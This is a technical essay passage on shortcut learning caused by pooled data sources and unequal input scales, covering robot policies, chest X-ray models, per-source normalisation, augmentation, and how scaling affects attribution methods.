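Differences between sources can remain even in a small part of a normalised image. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined chest X-rays from four public collections and normalised them all with the same fixed means and standard deviations. A network could still tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an image.

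### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Robot-learning researchers pool data on a larger scale. A *generalist robot policy* is a model that turns camera pictures, and usually a written instruction, into movements for many different tasks. Many of these policies are trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recorded episodes from data sets that different laboratories gathered separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation. All three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one of the pooled data sets, and the can task occurs only in another.

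Xing and colleagues measured how varied and how separate 27 of these data sets are. They used pretrained image networks to convert the first picture of each episode into a unit vector. The similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is $e^{-t\|a-b\|^2}$, where a larger $t$ means that pictures must be more alike to count as similar. A data set's *diversity* is one divided by the average similarity between two of its own episodes. *Disparity* is one divided by the average similarity between episodes from different data sets. Disparity covers more than a difference in averages, since two data sets could have the same average and still contain no similar pictures.

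The robot data sets were far less diverse than standard image collections, in most cases by orders of magnitude. Measured by disparity, they were further apart than the image collections when $t$ was large and closer together when $t$ was small. Most of the robot data sets show indoor tabletops, so none is very far from the rest, but images from different data sets are rarely close to identical. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one data set.

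To explain why this structure encourages shortcuts, the paper considers two equally large data sets. Let $u$ be a factor that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ one that does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. The two are independent within each data set. If the data sets have no value of either factor in common, the *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is

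$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both data sets. With one position and one viewpoint per data set, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common viewpoints in each, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so $C$ is 12 and the result is 0.25.

The paper proves that the mutual information before normalisation is exactly one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always identifies the data set and therefore which half of the positions to expect. This makes the drop less reassuring, since diversity gives the model more to learn besides that bit but doesn't remove it.

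A second proposition covers data sets that share some values. It gives the bound

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4 - O}{C + 4 - O},$$

where $O$ measures the overlap and reaches 4 when the data sets share every value. The bound is then zero, which would mean that full overlap removes the correlation. This is not true in general. Suppose that both data sets contain the same two positions and the same two viewpoints, but the first uses position 1 and viewpoint 1 in 90% of its episodes each, and the second uses them in 10%. The overlap is complete, yet $\bar{I}$ is 0.32. The proof works if the shared values are equally common in both data sets, so a team that wants to break a shortcut has to match proportions as well as include every value.

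Xing and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with a robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. One training set showed some bowl positions from one range of viewpoints, and the other showed different positions from another range. The test showed each set's positions from the other set's viewpoints. People watched the recordings and gave each trial a *shortcut score*: 1 if the robot clearly went for the position paired with that viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it tried to do the right task, even if it failed.

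The researchers tested three policies, including π0, which its developers had already trained on large robot data sets. All three relied less on the viewpoint when each range was wider or the two ranges were closer together, and their success rates rose from zero. Having more bowl positions also helped the two policies that take instructions, but not the one that uses only images. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, one policy's success rate dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a task.

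In the distance experiments, the ranges moved apart while the viewpoint still identified the data set perfectly, which fits the idea that disparity itself matters. But a policy may also generalise less well to a more distant viewpoint, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of variance on learning speed.

### A large disparity is not enough

The argument about learning speed comes from a linear model. When training starts with all coefficients at zero, each coefficient's slope is proportional to the covariance of its input with the target. Xing and colleagues point out that moving two sources' averages $t$ times further apart makes this covariance roughly $t$ times larger. They conclude that shortcuts become more likely if a spurious correlation exists and the irrelevant factor has the larger disparity.

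Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, turn this into a proposition that drops the first condition from its statement: early learning favours the feature with more variance across the mixed data. Their proof uses the variance formula from the start of this section, and then says that a larger variance "generally leads to a larger covariance magnitude". That step doesn't follow. For two equally large sources, the covariance splits up in the same way as the variance:

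$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{\text{Cov}_1(x,y) + \text{Cov}_2(x,y)}{2} + \frac{\Delta_x \Delta_y}{4},$$

where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the differences between the sources' averages for the input and the target. The disparity in $x$ counts only in proportion to the disparity in $y$. If customers of both banks repay equally often, $\Delta_y$ is zero, and even an enormous difference in balances adds nothing to the initial slope. If 95% repay at the bank with the higher balances and 75% at the other, a difference of 6 in the balance column adds $6 \times 0.2 / 4 = 0.3$. Real repayment rates are never exactly equal, so a very large disparity could still magnify a small accidental difference.

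Standardising the pooled column limits this effect, because the initial slope then depends only on the column's correlation with the target. If the column is unrelated to repayment within each bank, a difference of 2 between the banks' averages gives it 71% of the correlation that a column naming the bank would have. A difference of 6 gives it 95%, and no difference can give it more than 100%. A growing difference therefore can't speed up learning indefinitely, but when the difference is large, the column is still almost as good a shortcut as the bank's name.

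An older medical study tests the missing condition directly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, is the source of the earlier example in which a network recognised hospitals from a metal token. In one experiment, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Overall, 5% of each sample had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each sample and measured how often it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it:

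| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Score on new patients from both | Score at a third hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pictures from the two hospitals were easy to tell apart throughout. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of them, and the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the image features than pneumonia did. Yet when the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the pneumonia network did about as well at the third hospital system as at the first two. A large gap appeared only when the hospital also predicted the disease. The third system had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but most of the gaps between the last two columns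 are too large to be due to chance.

### Normalising within each source

The most direct remedy is to give each source its own centre and scale factor. In the banking example, this removes the 90% because balances at each bank then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Separate normalisation for each source is common in robot learning, where sources differ in spread as well as in average. *AtomEgo* (2026) computes separate statistics for every robot data set, and *EgoBridge* (2025) standardises human and robot data separately, citing earlier work in which this helped joint training. *DUO Policy* (2026) explains that a person moving a hand takes much larger steps than a remotely controlled robot, so standardising the two together squeezes the robot's movements into a narrow band around zero. If the human steps have ten times the standard deviation and both sources contribute equal amounts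 of data, the robot's movements have a standard deviation of 0.14 after joint standardisation. The fine corrections that the robot most needs to learn then contribute little to training.

*VLA Foundry* (2026) can instead merge the statistics of several data sets by taking the smallest minimum and the largest maximum across them. The source with the widest range then sets the scale for all the others.

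Standardising each source with its own statistics erases real differences between sources along with accidental ones. If customers of the first bank have higher balances and are therefore safer borrowers, the model should be able to use that difference. After separate standardisation, however, a customer with an average balance for their bank has a value of 0 at either bank. The bank using the model also needs to know each new applicant's source, and it has no statistics for a third bank's customers until it has collected some. Like any other statistics, these also go out of date.

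The choice of statistics can even reverse the direction of a robot's movement. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a policy learns a movement using one data set's statistics and carries it out using another's. For example, if vertical steps in the first data set range from −1 to 3 centimetres, scaling that range to run from −1 to 1 turns a step of 0.5 centimetres *up* into −0.25. If steps in the second data set range from −2 to 2 centimetres, the robot converts −0.25 back into a step of 0.5 centimetres *down*.

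Duan and colleagues avoid this by storing the direction of a movement separately from its size, so that only the size needs rescaling. In simulation, adding four data sets to the original one lowered a conventional policy's success rate from 40.0% to 33.0%, while theirs rose from 40.7% to 43.3%. That rise is eight more successes in 300 trials, so the safer conclusion is that the extra data did no visible harm. Their method also makes the policy less sensitive to the speed of the demonstrations, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from fixing the normalisation.

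Normalising each source separately may also fail to hide the source. It matches each column's average and spread, but a network can still recognise a scanner from the texture of its pictures or from correlations between columns. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat to features that large pretrained networks had extracted from tissue slides. ComBat is a popular method that removes each medical centre's shift and scale while trying to preserve biological differences. The score for accuracy and robustness got worse in 34 of 48 set-ups and better in the other 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. The paper suggests that the correction may sometimes remove useful information.

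### Adding overlap or balancing the sources

The covariance formula suggests another approach, which is to leave the inputs alone and break the link between source and target. Xing and colleagues did this on a real robot arm. They trained π0 on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, and then swapped the cameras. In one variant, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by *both* cameras. In another, they used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other camera's position:

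| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The success with the third object is more surprising, because the original two tasks were still tied to their cameras. After training on one task from both viewpoints, the policy apparently learned to ignore the viewpoint in the others too. The experiment was small, with 20 demonstrations per original task and ten trials per condition, and adding the third object also increased the amount of training data.

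Rebalancing existing data can work too. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with a different background colour. When the background was the colour associated with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have and succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84%.

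Adding data without such a correction can do harm. Compton and colleagues compared networks trained on one hospital's X-rays with networks trained on two hospitals' X-rays, for nine diagnostic labels. They divided patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and scored each network on the group where it did worst. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital lowered this score, even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as one would expect if the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

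The researchers then balanced the sources by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both had the same disease rate. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of them then did better than a single hospital's data. Where adding the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing lowered the score in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards data.

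These figures may overstate the role of the shortcut. Adding a hospital with little disease also lowers the overall disease rate, which makes a network less likely to diagnose disease in any patient, and balancing raises the rate again. Zech and colleagues kept the overall rate at 5% and used a score that doesn't depend on the threshold for a diagnosis, so their experiment is better evidence for balancing.

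### Augmentation and the right amount of it

When collecting overlapping data is too expensive, a team can generate it. Besides the new camera views, Xing and colleagues cut objects out of one data set's pictures and pasted them into the other's. This lowered the shortcut score from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation and from 0.8 to about 0.25 on a real robot.

Tong and colleagues generate whole videos by changing the background or lighting in the first frame of a recording and then producing matching video for all the robot's cameras, using the outlines in the original to preserve the movements. They argue that too much synthetic material can overwhelm the real demonstrations, and propose a way to choose the mixture of the two before training. A pretrained network extracts features from every frame, and the researchers project them onto the direction in which the features vary most. They then divide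 the size of the average along that direction by the standard deviation, call the result the *signal-to-noise ratio*, and choose the mixture where it peaks before a sharp drop.

They tested the rule on a policy for folding clothes. The robustness score below rewards smaller errors in predicted movements under new lighting, and falls if errors under familiar conditions grow:

| Real to synthetic data | Signal-to-noise ratio | Robustness score |
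|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 100 : 100 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 100 : 200 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 100 : 300 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 100 : 400 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
| 100 : 500 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

The rule picks the second row, which is close to the best. But the ratio predicts robustness poorly overall. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.14, or 0.62 without the first row, whose score is zero by definition. The drop at 100 : 300 results from pooling. Real and synthetic features have averages on opposite sides of zero, and at that mixture they nearly cancel, while the standard deviation hardly changes. Adding a constant to every feature would move the drop elsewhere without changing what a policy could learn from the data. On a second task, picking up a toy, the ratio was highest with no synthetic data, so following the rule would have meant using no augmentation.

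Augmentation nevertheless worked very well on that task. With new backgrounds, π0's success rate rose from 5% to 85% for the toy and from 10% to 85% for folding clothes, and another policy's rose from 0% to 85% for the toy. Success under familiar conditions also rose by 15 to 30 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The baselines were trained only on real data, so the results are strong evidence for adding synthetic videos but provide little evidence about the rule for choosing how many. The experiments also didn't vary the disparity between sources, so they don't test the proposition about early learning.

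Whether augmentation is enough depends on what it varies. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues more generally that adding data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies with the same architecture and the same augmented data. One of them also learned from an encoder trained to give the same output for a scene under different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. Both succeeded in about 82% of trials under the original conditions. When the researchers changed the camera, lighting or background or added image noise, the policy with only the augmented data averaged 38.2%, and the policy that also learned from the encoder averaged 69.1%. The difference was largest for image noise, at 6.3% against 68.7%,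 even though the augmented data included degraded images.

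## How unequal scales distort explanations of a model

People who suspect that a model relies on the wrong attribute usually look first at an explanation of it, such as its coefficients or an attribution for each input. If income ranks highest, the model may still be sound, because some of these scores depend on the units of the inputs, and then all that's needed is a better score. But if the model does rely too much on income, only a different model will help.

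### Coefficients with and without units

Take a bank whose linear model computes a repayment score from four attributes:

$$0.00002 \times \text{income} + 0.01 \times \text{age} + 0.5 \times \text{homeowner} - 1 \times \text{bankruptcy} + \text{constant}.$$

Income is in dollars, and the last two attributes are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". As the first section explained, measuring income in thousands of dollars changes its coefficient to 0.02 but leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged. Someone who ranks attributes by their coefficients would therefore judge age 500 times as important as income before the change, and income twice as important as age after it.

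Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its attribute removes the unit. Assume standard deviations of 20,000 dollars and 12 years, as before, and suppose that half of the applicants own a home and 1% have a past bankruptcy:

| Attribute | Coefficient, income in dollars | Coefficient, income in thousands | Per standard deviation | Gelman's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
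| Age | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Homeowner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bankruptcy | −1 | −1 | −0.10 | −1 |

The last column follows Andrew Gelman's proposal in *Scaling Regression Inputs by Dividing by Two Standard Deviations* (2008) for making continuous and yes-or-no inputs comparable. An evenly split yes-or-no input has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the step from "no" to "yes" covers two standard deviations. Gelman therefore divides continuous inputs by two standard deviations and leaves the two values of a yes-or-no input 1 apart. The coefficient for income then compares a fairly high income with a fairly low one, much as the coefficient for home ownership compares owners with non-owners. Dividing income by one standard deviation and leaving home ownership alone would give coefficients of 0.40 for income and 0.5 for home ownership, and home ownership would wrongly seem to matter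 more.

The two scales differ most on bankruptcy, which has the smallest effect per standard deviation and the largest on Gelman's scale. Its effect per standard deviation is small because so few applicants have a past bankruptcy that it adds little to the variation in scores. On Gelman's scale its effect is −1, because a past bankruptcy lowers an applicant's score by 1. A bank that wants to know how it treats bankrupt applicants needs the figure from Gelman's scale.

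An effect per standard deviation depends on the data as well as the model. At a branch where incomes have a standard deviation of only 5,000 dollars, the same model has an income effect of 0.10 per standard deviation instead of 0.40. An analyst who compared branches by these numbers would find a difference between two identical models.

### Scores for a single applicant

A neural network has no single coefficient for income, because the effect of extra income can depend on everything else about the applicant. Attribution methods often start from the *gradient* instead, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each input for one particular case. In a linear model that slope is just the coefficient $\beta$, which makes it easy to see what each method depends on:

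| Method | Score in a linear model | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $\beta$ | the unit |
| Gradient times input | $\beta x$ | the zero point |
| Integrated gradients | $\beta(x - b)$ | the baseline $b$ |
| Shapley value | $\beta(x - m)$ | the comparison group, with mean $m$ |
| Permutation importance | $2\beta^2\sigma^2$ | the variance $\sigma^2$ in the test data |

Raw gradients, like raw coefficients, depend on the units of the inputs. This matters less for pictures, where all pixels share a unit, than for a bank's table, where columns can have different units.

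Multiplying the gradient by the input cancels the unit, since 0.00002 × 50,000 and 0.02 × 50 are both 1, but the score still depends on where the input's scale has its zero. An applicant aged 35 gets a score of 0.35 for age. If the bank records year of birth instead, the coefficient becomes −0.01 and the constant changes to compensate, so in 2026 the model makes the same predictions as before. But the applicant's birth year, 1991, gets a score of −19.91, so birth year seems about 20 times as influential as income, and in the opposite direction.

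*Integrated gradients* replaces the accidental zero with a baseline that the analyst chooses. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the actual case $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. Analysts often choose a baseline of all zeros, but the meaning of zero depends on the normalisation. Suppose incomes average 50,000 dollars and the lowest is 10,000. Zero means no income in the raw data, an average income after standardisation and the lowest income after min-max scaling. For an applicant who earns 50,000 dollars, three equivalent linear models, one for each version of the data, would give income scores of 1.0, 0 and 0.8.

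An attribute's *Shapley value* is the average change in the prediction when that attribute is revealed, taken over all the orders in which an applicant's attributes could be revealed. Attributes not yet revealed take values from a comparison group. The formula in the table holds if those values are filled in without regard to the revealed attributes. The Shapley value does not depend on units or zero points, but it does depend on the comparison group. The same applicant's income gets a value of 0 when compared with all applicants, and 0.4 when compared with rejected applicants if those earn 30,000 dollars on average.

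Permutation importance scrambles a column and measures how much the error rises, like the model reliance of Fisher and colleagues. It needs no baseline. For a least-squares model, the formula for the rise in squared error contains the *square* of the effect per standard deviation. Income scores 0.32 and age about 0.029, a ratio of 11, although their effects per standard deviation differ by a factor of only 3.3. Two unit-free scores can therefore rank the attributes in the same order but show very different gaps between them. Scrambling also produces unlikely applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a director's income, and the model may not have been trained on anyone like that.

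Changing an input's units leaves these scores the same only if the model's predictions also stay the same. With a ridge penalty or early stopping, changing the units produces a different model, so a good score should change too.

### Trees and attributes with many values

Units don't affect decision trees, but the importance scores that tree software commonly reports are biased towards attributes with many distinct values. Each score adds up how much purer the groups become whenever the tree splits on that attribute. More distinct values mean more possible thresholds, and so more chances for the attribute to look useful by accident.

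A decision tree can credit an attribute with removing more impurity simply because the attribute offers more possible splits. Suppose that two of four loan applicants repaid and two did not. Impurity is the chance that two random draws from a group, with replacement, have different outcomes, so it starts at 0.5. A yes-or-no attribute with two applicants on each side and a serial number that is different for everyone are both unrelated to repayment. The yes-or-no attribute allows one split. In a third of all possible arrangements, this split separates the outcomes perfectly and removes the whole 0.5. Otherwise it removes nothing, so the average reduction is 0.17. The serial number also allows an even split, with the same one-in-three chance of being perfect. When that fails, the tree can split off the first applicant alone, which always removes 0.17, so the average reduction is 0.28.

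The bias towards columns with many distinct values is not a form of input-scale dominance, because multiplying a column by a constant leaves the number of distinct values unchanged. Rounding does change that number, so incomes rounded to the nearest thousand dollars offer fewer thresholds than exact incomes. Permutation importance on held-out cases largely avoids the bias. A serial number that helped to fit the training data doesn't help with new applicants, so scrambling it does not make the predictions worse on average.

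### When centring makes a model harder to read

Normalisation makes coefficients comparable, but it can also take away their meaning. In *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks*, for example, Dang, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to predict the binding energy of atomic nuclei, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. A formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid accounts for most of this energy. The networks had to predict the rest using five quantities that express symmetries of the nuclear force. One of the five measures how strongly the nucleus is deformed and is close to zero for a spherical nucleus.

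Two of the networks take the five quantities as inputs. Because the quantities have very different scales, the researchers standardised them to stop the large ones from dominating the gradients. They also expected standardisation to ensure that the importance a model gives each input reflects its predictive value, but it cannot guarantee this, because equal variances leave many other imbalances in place. They did not train a network on unstandardised inputs for comparison.

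The third network, which they call WINN, takes only the numbers of neutrons and protons, $N$ and $Z$, in standardised form. It outputs five coefficients for each nucleus, and the prediction is the sum of the five quantities, each multiplied by its coefficient. Dang and colleagues divided these quantities by their standard deviations but deliberately did not subtract their means. The reason becomes clear from a single term. If a quantity $q$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its centred version would contribute

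$$a(N,Z)\,\frac{q - \mu}{\sigma} = a(N,Z)\,\frac{q}{\sigma} - a(N,Z)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In an ordinary regression, $a$ is the same for every case, so the constant absorbs the last part. Here $a$ differs between nuclei, so no constant can absorb it. A spherical nucleus, with $q = 0$, would get a contribution from a deformation it doesn't have. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't cause this problem, because a value of zero stays zero.

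WINN, the readable model, was also the most accurate of the three. On 71 nuclei that physicists first measured after the training data appeared, its root-mean-square error was 0.412 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with 0.856 and 0.831 for the others. When it was trained on a fifth of the older data instead of four-fifths, its error was still only 0.774 MeV. The networks differ in their whole design, so we can learn little about centring from this comparison.

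The researchers then compared Shapley values for one of the conventional networks with the terms of WINN, which can be read directly without an attribution method. Both ranked a quantity tied to Wigner's SU(4) symmetry first. When the researchers retrained WINN 30 times with different starting points and activation functions, the same two quantities ranked highest every time, and the full order stayed the same in 27 runs.

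I would be tempted to call that settled, but the design of WINN leaves room for doubt.

Two of the five quantities, including the top-ranked one, are almost exact functions of the difference between $N$ and $Z$. Since each coefficient can vary freely from nucleus to nucleus, WINN could raise the coefficient of one and lower that of the other without changing its predictions. The data therefore cannot determine how much importance each quantity receives, and the result depends on how training proceeds. During training, the gradient for each coefficient is proportional to the quantity it multiplies, so different scale factors might change the relative importance of the two quantities. None of the 30 runs varied the scale factors.

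### When the explanation is right and the model is wrong

Even an accurate attribution must be compared with something else to reveal a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses two extra models for the comparison. Suppose a network diagnoses fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, and its developers suspect it of using the patient's sex as a shortcut. The paper's method, OSCAR, requires a second network, trained on data in which the condition is about equally common in both sexes, and a third that predicts sex. For every test picture, OSCAR averages each network's attributions within regions and ranks the regions. Each network's profile consists of the median rank of each region across all pictures.

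If the suspect network relies on sex, its profile should resemble that of the sex predictor. Some resemblance is innocent, because both may look at the lungs. One of OSCAR's measures is therefore a partial correlation, which can take out what the suspect network (T) and the sex predictor (S) each share with the balanced network (B):

$$r_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

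If the correlations are 0.8 between T and S, 0.6 between T and B, and 0.5 between S and B, the partial correlation between T and S controlling for B is 0.72, so most of the resemblance to the sex predictor remains.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable across repeated runs and changed with how strongly the sensitive attribute was linked to the right answer in training. At test time, weakening the regions OSCAR identified reduced the disadvantage of the worst-served group without retraining.

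Ranking prevents a network from appearing to rely more on its inputs just because its gradients are larger overall, but it does not remove the effect of the inputs' own scale. If the attributions are gradients multiplied by pixel values, bright regions will tend to rank high for all three networks, so the networks' profiles will be correlated even without a shortcut. The partial correlation should remove part of this effect. OSCAR also requires someone to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. Because it locates regions, it cannot separate two cues in the same place, such as an object's colour and shape.

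All this assumes that the attribution method works. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, using pictures whose content they controlled completely. A cellular automaton draws a picture row by row, and a fixed rule determines each cell from a few neighbouring cells in the row above. The networks had to distinguish these pictures from copies with shuffled cells.

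The researchers divided each picture into four quadrants. They left one intact, shuffled the rows in another and the columns in a third, and shuffled both in the last, which then held no useful information. A good attribution method should give the intact quadrant the most credit and the fully shuffled one the least. When the quadrants had fixed positions, every gradient-based method except one passed this test on the VGG19 network. Only two methods passed on fully retrained versions of GoogleNet and ResNet18, although these networks classified the pictures almost perfectly. Random positions weakened the contrast between the quadrants. Three methods that change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output failed throughout.

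Some of the failures may not be the methods' fault. Occlusion, one of the three methods that failed, hid at most three of the picture's 2,500 pixels at a time. The rest of the picture repeats the same pattern, so a confident network's output would hardly change. Lei and colleagues also used baselines of zero for occlusion and integrated gradients. With that baseline, integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any cell that enters the network as 0, although the 0s are as much a part of the pattern as the 1s. This probably had little effect on the comparison between quadrants, because shuffling a quadrant doesn't change its number of zeros. Some methods may also have passed too easily, because a version of VGG19 with only its last layers retrained favoured the top left corner, where the intact quadrant was in the fixed arrangement.

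The same study found that a useful cue can be small. The researchers shuffled everything outside a central square. With a simple rule, the network lost almost no accuracy until the square had nearly vanished, but with a harder rule, accuracy fell steadily as the square shrank. When they put two rules side by side, accuracy mostly matched what the network could achieve with the simpler one, even when that rule filled only a fifth of the picture. This limits Wolff and Wolff's finding that networks rely more on the larger object, because here simplicity mattered more than area. The evidence is indirect, though. Both parts of a picture always gave the same answer, so accuracy alone can't show that the network did not use the harder part. The researchers also did not vary the scale of the pixel values separately.

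In a more recent case from materials science, researchers at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks in a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. Both networks estimated the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from diffractograms, which record how the material scatters X-rays. The researchers first trained one network on ordinary photographs and the other on both photographs and simulated diffractograms. They then fine-tuned both on the same small set of 250 real diffractograms.

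The two networks were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first used background texture and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces. The explanation was correct, and it exposed a fault that was not visible in the accuracy figures.

The obvious explanation is that the networks differed in their earlier training, and nothing in Radar Digital's account identifies scale as the cause. Bragg peaks normally stand out from the background, so the faulty network seems to have relied on the signal that was weaker per pixel. The background covers more of the picture, and area can act like scale, but only an experiment that varied area or scale could show that it did so here.

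### A test for scale as the cause

Such an experiment is simple when the suspect attribute has its own column. The analyst normalises the data as usual, multiplies that column by a factor such as 4 or ¼ in both the training and the test data, and retrains the model. The attribute's predictivity stays the same, so if the model's reliance on it changes, scale is a cause.

An analyst can detect this reliance only in cases where the attributes point to different outcomes, such as an applicant whose income suggests repayment but whose employment record suggests default. One way to find these cases is to train one model on income alone and another on all the other attributes, then select the applicants for whom their predictions differ. The analyst then counts how often the full model's prediction matches that of the income-only model. The shortcut-bias measure of Hermann and colleagues works on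 the same principle.

A calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that income and employment record are independent, equally useful and standardised, and that a linear model predicts repayment from both. Without a penalty, least squares gives them equal weight. Now add a ridge penalty strong enough to halve both coefficients, and keep it fixed while rescaling income. Among applicants whose two attributes point in opposite directions, the model sides with income this often:

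| Factor applied to income | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 50% | 7% |
| ½ | 50% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 50% | 69% |

If the result is flat, as in the middle column, any excessive reliance on income has a cause other than scale, such as a link with the outcome that holds only in the training data. If the result rises, scale contributes to the reliance. The right factor depends on how reliable income will be in new conditions, which this result does not measure.

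Several details can spoil the test. Software that standardises inputs by default, such as glmnet, would cancel the factor without warning. Any random noise that training adds to the column has to grow with the factor, or the attribute's reliability changes too. Neural networks need several random starts for each factor, because two runs with identical data can differ. The learning rate is harder to handle. Keeping it fixed tests whether scale matters in the existing set-up, while retuning it for each factor tests whether the effect would persist after careful tuning, and the two results may differ.

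The test also has to multiply the feature itself. When a feature is spread over many columns, as wealth was in the account-activity example, multiplying one column changes the feature's scale only slightly. In pictures, researchers would have to enlarge the cue or raise its contrast, as Wolff and Wolff did when they swapped the sizes of their features. They would then have to check that the change had not also made the cue easier to recognise.
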